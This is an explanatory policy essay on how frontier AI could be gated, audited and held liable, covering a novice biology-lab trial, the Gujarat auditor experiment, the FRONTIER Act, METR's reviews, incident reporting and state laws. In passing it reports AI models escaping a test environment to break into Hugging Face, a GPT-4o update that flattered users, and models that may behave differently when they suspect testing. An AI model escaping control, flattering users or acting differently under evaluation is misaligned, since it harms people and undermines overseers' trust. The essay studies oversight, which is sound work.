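### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to test AI as if it were a drug. From June to August 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the researchers used harmless materials to test whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

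Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly students, with little or no laboratory experience. They gave everyone a four-hour lesson in using AI, then assigned them at random to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks, with no instruction except in safety. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

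The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

AI still seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and people with AI were more likely to reach 21 of them. Across all tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

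The trial was too small to settle the main question. The researchers had expected about 19% of people without AI and 40% of those with it to complete the core tasks. So few in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a very large benefit from AI than against a moderate one.

Models had beaten experts on written biology questions, but the trial showed that beginners often could not get good help from them or tell when an answer was wrong. The models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Written tests can therefore make a danger look greater than it is, as well as miss one. A regulator that had relied on them might have held back models that made little practical difference to beginners.

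But the result is already old. When the trial began, participants had models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left. Developers had released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and by December the original ones were about a year and a half old. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since more skilled users, better tools or newer models could do more. A trial of a blood pressure pill doesn't go out of date in this way, because the pill sold in 2026 is the same one tested in 2025.

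### Present is easier to prove than absent

A test before release can show that a model has a dangerous ability, as Zero Energy did with a dozen runs and a few thousand dollars. Testers have to rule out cheating and setup errors, but they do not need a complete list of dangers or a sample that resembles real use.

A test can also show that a particular kind of accident is uncommon. Kaur calculates that 299 independent requests with no failure are enough to reject a failure rate of 1%. This holds only for requests like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect it is being tested.

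It is much harder to show that a danger is absent than to show that it is present. Testers can make a good case for absence when a model fails at something far easier than the real task, even with expert help and good tools. For example, a model that cannot break into a badly defended network is unlikely to break into a bank's. Developers could make that argument about earlier models, but it gets weaker as models complete the hardest tests available. If a model can do the dangerous thing but has been trained to refuse, testers have to determine whether anyone can get around the refusal. So far, they have not been able to rule that out, however many safe answers the model gives.

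An authority could therefore use test results to refuse a model or set conditions on its release, but it would find it harder to use them to declare a model safe. Drug-style approval would require the developer to prove safety, and nobody yet has a test that could prove this for the most serious dangers. If the authority insisted on proof anyway, it would have to refuse every capable model or treat clean results as stronger evidence than they are.

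## Who tests, who pays and who judges

Because a clean test result proves so little, a lot depends on who runs and interprets the tests. AI developers usually choose their outside testers, as food companies choose their auditors. The best evidence of how choosing one's own tester affects the results comes from polluting factories in India.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

In the state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, whose report also goes to the state regulator. The safeguards are strict on paper. Auditors need a certificate, can lose it for filing false reports, and cannot audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

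Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories, picked 233 of them at random and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover a full set of measurements.
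- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. The researchers later sent the same engineers to a sample of factories in both groups to check the auditors' readings. Under the old system, the engineers found about 56% of readings within the legal limit, but the auditors reported nearly 85%, so about 29% of readings were false passes. Under the new system, about 5% were false passes.

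Auditors under the old system tended to report numbers just inside the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant would cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors themselves.

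Factories in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories in the old system. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of that gap, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

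The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because the factories got them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped by itself. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and a reputation for leniency still brings auditors business if factories choose them.

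An AI regulator could copy some of the Gujarat audit experiment. A second laboratory can rerun a test of a model's hacking ability, much as an engineer can take a second reading from a chimney. A judgment that a company's safety plan is good enough can't be checked this way, because there is no true value to compare it with. Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder, because very few organizations can assess a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year.

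### Four possible judges

An AI law could leave the decision to the developer, to an auditor the developer hires, to a private body with a government license, or to a government agency.

| Judge | Expertise | Independence from the developer | Exposure to politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Highest | None | Low |
| An auditor it hires | Can be high | Weak if the developer can replace it | Low |
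| A licensed private body | Can be high, with a minimum set by government | Better, if officials are willing to revoke licenses | Some, through the license |
| A government agency | Depends on hiring and pay | Strongest, though officials can grow too close to the industry | Highest |

The developer knows its model best and can test it throughout training. It sometimes decides against its own commercial interest, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But its testers work for a company that loses money when they reject a model. The Boeing employees who certified much of the 737 MAX had the same conflict of interest.

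A hired auditor sees several companies and can compare them, but it has an incentive to please the companies that pay it, as in Gujarat and in the food audits before the peanut and melon outbreaks. Credit ratings have the same problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

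A license gives the auditor something to lose besides a customer. This helps only if the government finds out about bad audits and acts on them. The auditors in Gujarat already had government certificates, and the threat of losing them had not stopped the auditors from filing false reports.

A government agency doesn't need a developer's repeat business. It can also use secret intelligence, for example about which groups are trying to build biological weapons. However, it has to compete with AI companies for staff. Its officials may come to adopt the industry's views, especially if they hope to work for an AI company later, a problem known as *regulatory capture*. An elected government can also cut the agency's budget or replace its head, as the recent history of the FDA shows.

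An agency without a basis in law is especially exposed, because an administration can reshape it on its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee advanced a bill that would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, a basis in law.

### A market for regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments decide what results they want and license competing private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which one. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public.

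For self-driving cars, for example, a government might set a maximum number of serious crashes per million miles. One private regulator could rely on simulations and another on data from the cars' sensors. Officials could count the crashes and revoke the license of any regulator if the cars it oversaw exceeded the limit, so they would not need to know in advance which method was better.

The count stops the most lenient regulator from winning all the customers, but there are almost no catastrophes to count. Suppose the companies under a careless regulator have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. There is still about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) that five years will pass without one, in which case the careless regulator will look as good as a careful one. The government would then have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed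 to supply.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give licensed private assessors a role in U.S. law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on July 23. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone version of part of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act.

A developer's duties would depend on the computing power behind its models and on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

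| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Publish a report with each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Register, publish a safety framework, and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the framework |
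| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed *independent verification organization* (IVO) to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, saying the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". But under the bill's revenue test, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would not need an IVO, however dangerous its models were. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

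**The bill would not make a developer wait for an IVO's assessment before releasing a model.** The developer would only have to register and publish its own report by the time of release. Section 5 requires "ongoing assessment" of the company, with a report at least every six months. An IVO would also have seven days to report if it found that an earlier favorable conclusion no longer held, for instance because a new model had unexpected abilities. The bill is therefore closer to regular inspection of the firm than to drug approval.

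The IVO would also have limited power over a developer that rejected its advice. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond to an IVO report. The IVO would then tell the developer whether it considered the response adequate, and the developer would have to include that opinion in its own report to the government. The bill sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation, although officials could write rules that make some corrections compulsory.

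If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A first order could last up to 45 days, and later ones up to 90 days each. At a hearing, the secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order, whereas in drug approval the burden of proof is on the company.

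These emergency powers also come with some protection against political misuse. The secretary would have to give written reasons for any order after the first, and a developer could challenge it in court. Nobody in the government, including the president, could use another legal route to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

An IVO would judge whether a developer's safeguards are enough to ensure that the model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers cases where a model helps with weapons, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes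 human control.

The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but for one drug with a short list of uses. An IVO would have to estimate the benefits of a model that millions of people use for different things, and testers who know how to break into networks may not know how to do this. The bill gives no method for estimating these benefits and, unlike aviation rules, sets no maximum acceptable risk.

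The test could also be too easy to pass. Suppose a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. Its expected harm is $10 billion, so it passes. It would pass even without a $50 million precaution that could halve the danger and so prevent $5 billion in expected harm. A better rule would also take into account whether any further precaution is worth its cost.

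### Licensing the judges

A new official in the Commerce Department, the under secretary for AI security, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with changes in AI. The under secretary could approve the plan only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

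The bill lists six grounds that would require the under secretary to revoke a license:

- The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Models that it verified fail the benefit-and-risk test.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It fails to meet its other duties under the law.

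An IVO could keep its license after a model failed if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This rule gives the IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing. The rule may also lead the IVO to list every conceivable problem to protect itself, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

The bill clearly includes only one of the four changes made in Gujarat, and in a weak form. The under secretary could order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings, but would not have to check a random share of them. The developer would still choose and pay its IVO, and the bill offers no bonus for accuracy. It tells the under secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest, which might limit how developers choose and pay IVOs. It also bars payment that depends on the result, but only for the annual audit of whether a company follows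 its own framework.

IVOs would be less exposed to lawsuits than TÜV Rheinland was over the French breast implants. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This limit might persuade more organizations to apply, since one lawsuit could ruin a small nonprofit, but it makes the threat of losing the license more important.

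In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. He also wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill after a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the website Hugging Face. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

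### How much an auditor needs to see

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion even if one read only the company's own summary and the other searched its records and questioned its staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor sees and can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides; can mainly judge a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
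| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's word; judges risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer claims on trust and examines the full range of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Sees enough to rule out any deception that would matter to the result | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include access to the model's internal workings, details of its training, records of how the company uses its computers, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. An AI system could also analyze material that the auditors may not see, though they would then have to trust that system.

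The highest level is difficult because an auditor would have to know that nothing important was missing. If a company secretly trained a second model, for example, the auditor might discover it only by accounting for all the company's computing power. The certifier of the French breast implants saw many documents, but the company hid the unauthorized gel before each visit.

Brundage and colleagues want companies to test the two upper levels in pilot projects and funders to pay for the research that would make them practical. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that could carry out such audits, including METR and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in creating demand for audits. That is a reason to have somebody else check whether audits improve safety, though it doesn't make the levels less useful.

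### Who else could pay

The same paper calls for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, it recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. It also recommends a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction.

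Developers could instead pay into a central fund that pays the auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment. The money would still come from the industry, but no company could withhold it from an auditor it disliked. Auditors could also charge in advance, as credit rating agencies agreed to do in a 2008 deal with New York's attorney general. This is a weaker remedy, because a company could still choose a friendlier auditor next time.

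Customers could also pay, as Nestlé did when it sent its own auditors to the peanut plants. This works for faults that hurt the customer, such as a model writing bad software, but it does less for the risk of a biological attack, which falls mostly on people who never bought the product.

Insurers had a financial reason to find dangerous wiring because they paid for the fires. They would have the same reason to find dangerous AI models if they covered the damage, but Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

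Donors can also fund testing. METR relies mainly on donations and has not charged developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. A developer therefore can't punish METR by withholding a fee, but it can still refuse METR access to its models.

Brundage and colleagues also want someone to audit the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 to inspect firms that audit American public companies. An AI version could punish bad auditors by revoking their accreditation. Such a body would be the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's engineers if it repeated some of the auditors' work instead of only reading their reports.

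### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are a good test of private auditing at a developer's invitation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, examined Anthropic's argument that there was a very low risk of its models acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its risk report, but METR acknowledged that its own methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

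Anthropic again provided an unredacted report when METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) publicly said that another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were not detailed enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the company's report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence.

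METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with Anthropic, but it did not review whether the company was right to leave it out of the report. A developer can have good reasons to keep such evidence private, since details of how AI speeds up research could help its competitors. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment of what it saw, which is easier because METR has been willing to contradict the company. METR has since published its own study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

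The FRONTIER Act would let a developer remove trade secrets and security details from the public version of an IVO's report, but the government could read the whole report and review redactions that seemed too broad. Developers now give reviewers access voluntarily, and one that dislikes a review can decline the next. The Act would make access a legal duty.

### What employees can tell an auditor

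An auditor also depends on what a developer's employees are willing to say. If a researcher told an auditor about a worrying test result and the company fired her for sharing confidential information, her colleagues would probably tell the auditor less from then on, even if the firing was justified. It might be justified, because a company needs rules about confidential information even when it works with an auditor, and an employee could break them while trying to help.

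The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO access to a developer's staff, but it does not bar the developer from punishing employees for what they tell the IVO. Congress could add that ban and let employees speak to the IVO without a manager present. It could also specify what confidential information employees may share, so that the developer could not treat honest answers to the IVO as a breach of company policy.

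## Accountability after release: incident reports, recalls and liability

Even an auditor with full access cannot see the harm a model does after the audit ends. Other industries deal with harm after sale through mandatory incident reporting, databases that pool the reports, recall powers, and lawsuits.

### Twenty-one failed tires

In July 1998 Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, emailed the car safety regulator NHTSA about 21 claims in which the tread had peeled off a Firestone tire, mostly on Ford Explorers. NHTSA did not investigate, because 21 failures looked like very few among the millions of these tires Firestone had made. But State Farm insured only about a fifth of American cars, so the total number of failures was probably higher.

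Others had better evidence and did not share it. Firestone kept records of injury and damage claims. Ford began replacing the tires in Saudi Arabia in 1999, but no law required it to tell NHTSA. Keith Bradsher reported in the *New York Times* in 2001 that a group of plaintiffs' lawyers had noticed the pattern in 1996 but kept quiet because an investigation that found no defect would have hurt their clients' cases.

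In February 2000 a Houston television station reported on crashes involving Firestone tires, and viewers began sending complaints to NHTSA, which opened an investigation in May. That summer Ford analyzed Firestone's claims records and found that a few tire models, many of them from one factory in Illinois, accounted for most of the failures. Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tires in August, about 6.5 million of them still in use. NHTSA eventually linked 271 deaths to the tires.

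Within three months, Congress required manufacturers to send NHTSA regular figures on injury claims, warranty repairs and complaints, and to report recalls they conduct in other countries. NHTSA now receives evidence of minor failures long before anyone can prove a defect.

A regulator has to notice a pattern of failures before it can act on it. General Motors sold cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The regulator, NHTSA, considered investigating in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times. GM had changed the switch in 2006 but kept the old part number, so its records did not distinguish the bad switches from the good ones. An engineer working for the parents of a woman who died in one of the cars discovered the change by comparing an old switch with a new one. GM recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund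 accepted 124 death claims.

AI developers also change models without renaming them, so an incident report is much more useful if it identifies the exact version of the model, its tools and its standing instructions.

### Finding a signal in the reports

The FDA's database receives more than two million reports of side effects a year, but it cannot show how common a side effect is, because most cases go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported.

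Analysts look for side effects that are reported unusually often for one drug. Suppose liver failure makes up 30 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug, or 3%, but only 0.5% of reports about all other drugs, a ratio of 6. Under one common rule, analysts flag a side effect if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the result passes a statistical test. A flag is only a reason to investigate, since news coverage of a side effect can also produce a burst of reports.

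Carpenter and Ezell note that in 2023 a US government advisory committee recommended a similar reporting system for AI. The same arithmetic would work if developers described incidents consistently. A developer that runs its own model can do better by searching its records of users' prompts and the model's answers. If a new jailbreak appears online, the developer can check how often it has already worked. Drug companies can't look back in this way at every patient who took a pill. However, outsiders can't see the developer's records, and some business customers pay for services that don't keep them.

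### What a recall can reach

A car recall depends on owners bringing their cars in, and many never do, whereas a developer can change a hosted model for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the old version three days later. It later admitted that some testers had found the model's behavior slightly off, but it had released the update because other test results looked good. A government can also force a fast withdrawal, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

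Withdrawing a model can't undo what it has already done, such as giving someone instructions for a weapon. Withdrawal also cuts off customers who rely on the model, so developers have a reason to keep an older version ready.

None of this works for an open-weight model. The developer can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them. The developer doesn't know who those people are or what they do with the model. It can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the dangerous one has no reason to switch.

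Many of the best open-weight models also come from abroad. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis benchmark scores to compare open-weight models with the best closed models available to the public. He calculated that, as of December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. An American regulator could bar US companies from hosting a Chinese model, but it could not stop the developer from publishing it or most individuals from downloading it.

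If those gaps persist, holding back a dangerous closed model may give only a few months before people can download a comparable one. Three months is still useful if software companies can repair, in that time, the flaws that people could have used the model to exploit. It is much less useful against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

### Finding a hidden training run

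An approval rule also needs a way to catch developers who never apply. Training above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The chips and their cooling would use about 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Chip sellers, power companies and cloud providers would have records of a project that large.

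Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on frontier development can be verified and audited. This is plausible for the largest projects of companies that a government can inspect. It is harder to tell what a company's chips are doing, since a company with a large data center could secretly train a model there while claiming to serve customers. Inspectors would need data from the chips or access to the company's records of how it used them.

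Smaller projects are easier to miss. By the same arithmetic, fewer than 1,000 H100s could have trained DeepSeek's V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, in 100 days. A developer can also use *distillation*, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, to gain some of the larger model's abilities with much less computing. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes too little computing to detect this way.

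### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents, but only California's is in force. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, because developers operate in all three states.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
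|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put most duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) adds that New York's law has a few extra qualifications.

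California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects model weights and manages risks from using the model internally. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

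The law doesn't set a required level of safety for models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, defends this approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A company can be fined for breaking its own promises, but it can weaken them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

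Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report with sensitive details removed. As with the Colorado melon farm, the auditor's task is narrow. The auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements, including the developer's own framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough.

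### An incident that may not count

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the incident to European regulators as well as the public. It also notes that other analysts doubt whether American state laws are ready for such events.

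The California and Illinois definitions support that doubt. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts, but the laws define such a risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injures nobody could easily fall outside all of these categories.

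Under definitions like these, Boyden's 21 tires would have counted only after someone was hurt. Car makers now report complaints and warranty repairs because minor failures come before injuries. The federal FRONTIER Act would drop the injury condition for stolen weights and loss of control, according to the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

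The reports will go to different offices in each state, and the public won't see them. California will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing would help most if several developers had the same problem and each state knew about only one case.

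None of the three laws explicitly lets the state recall a model. From January, Illinois will forbid large developers to operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a license requirement, but the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

California may go further. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop recommendations on mandatory outside verification and emergency shutdowns. In November, he proposed minimum safety standards and a state power to shut down AI systems in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

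Congress could also remove the state rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, says the bill would override all three laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. It warns that the bill doesn't tie this override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, the state rules could stay blocked with nothing in their place.

### Does approval protect the seller?

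An approval law also has to settle whether people can still sue over an approved product. The Supreme Court has given different answers for medical devices and drugs.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. The FDA had approved the device through its strictest process. Congress had barred states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from federal ones, and the Supreme Court ruled that this blocked most lawsuits over devices approved through that process. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal rules. The Court stressed the thoroughness of the review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. In 1996, it had refused the same protection to devices cleared by comparison with older ones, a process that took about 20 hours.

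Diana Levine, a musician, lost her arm after an anti-nausea drug entered an artery, and a jury awarded her $7.4 million. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the manufacturer argued that the FDA's approval of its warning label prevented her from suing over the warning. The U.S. Supreme Court let the verdict stand because Congress had not barred such lawsuits for prescription drugs and the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. Two years later, the Court protected makers of generic drugs from similar claims because they have to copy the original drug's label.

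Whether an AI developer could still be sued would matter most after its model is approved. Suppose the developer learns of a jailbreak that is likely to cause $20 million in harm and would cost $5 million to fix. If it could lose the $20 million in court, fixing the jailbreak would save it money. If approval protected it from lawsuits, it would have a financial reason to fix the jailbreak only if the regulator ordered it to or might refuse to approve its next model.

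Protection from liability would give developers a strong reason to seek approval and disclose what the regulator wanted to know. It would also spare them from juries that disagree with the regulator about the same risk. But the case for protection depends on the quality of the review, and tests cannot yet show that a frontier model doesn't pose the gravest dangers. For now, the drug rule suits AI better, at least for developers that can change their models after release. A company that builds on someone else's model is more like a generic drug manufacturer, because it often can't fix the model itself.

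Moses reports that under California's SB 813, a voluntary audit by a state-recognized body is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. A court can therefore give a careful developer credit without dismissing the case. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would protect developers much more. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. This would resemble the protection in *Riegel*, but without any government review. The Illinois audit law and SB 53 both leave existing liability in place.

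### Could lawsuits and insurance replace approval?

Carpenter and Ezell describe libertarian critics of AI licensing who think liability and self-regulation could replace it. Courts don't need to define the product or list its dangers in advance. The developer, which knows most about its model, decides which precautions are worth their cost. If the law also made developers buy insurance, insurers could charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them.

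Liability works less well for harm that exceeds what the developer and its insurer can pay. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes charging developers for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million. Because the smaller accident has only a 1% chance of happening, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages when it does happen to make the developer bear that expected cost.

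This is a clever way to punish near misses, but a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. American courts would also have trouble awarding so much. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and in this example they would be 100 times the actual harm. The method also fails if the catastrophe happens before any near miss.

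American nuclear plants need a government license to operate, even though they are heavily insured. Each plant carries about $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators would contribute to a shared fund, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage above that amount.

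## The cost of delay and the cost of a wrong approval

Lawsuits and insurance deal with harm after it happens. A *gate*, any rule that keeps a product off the market until an authority approves it, is meant to prevent harm but can also cause it. The authority can approve a harmful product (a *false approval*) or hold back a good one (a *false delay*). Unless the tests improve, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

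### Why officials fear one error more

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said the agency could not find one congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing its approvals had been too frequent to count. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, attributes the difference to how visible the victims are. Patients injured by an approved drug can testify and blame the approval, but people who die for lack of a drug still under review usually never learn that it existed.

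This can make officials too cautious. FDA staff told Seidman about a colleague who distrusted drug companies, thought there were already enough drugs, and could block new heart drugs. The FDA approved none between 1968 and 1972.

The victims of delay are sometimes visible. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), an essay against approval for AI, reports that more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA in 1988 to demand experimental AIDS drugs.

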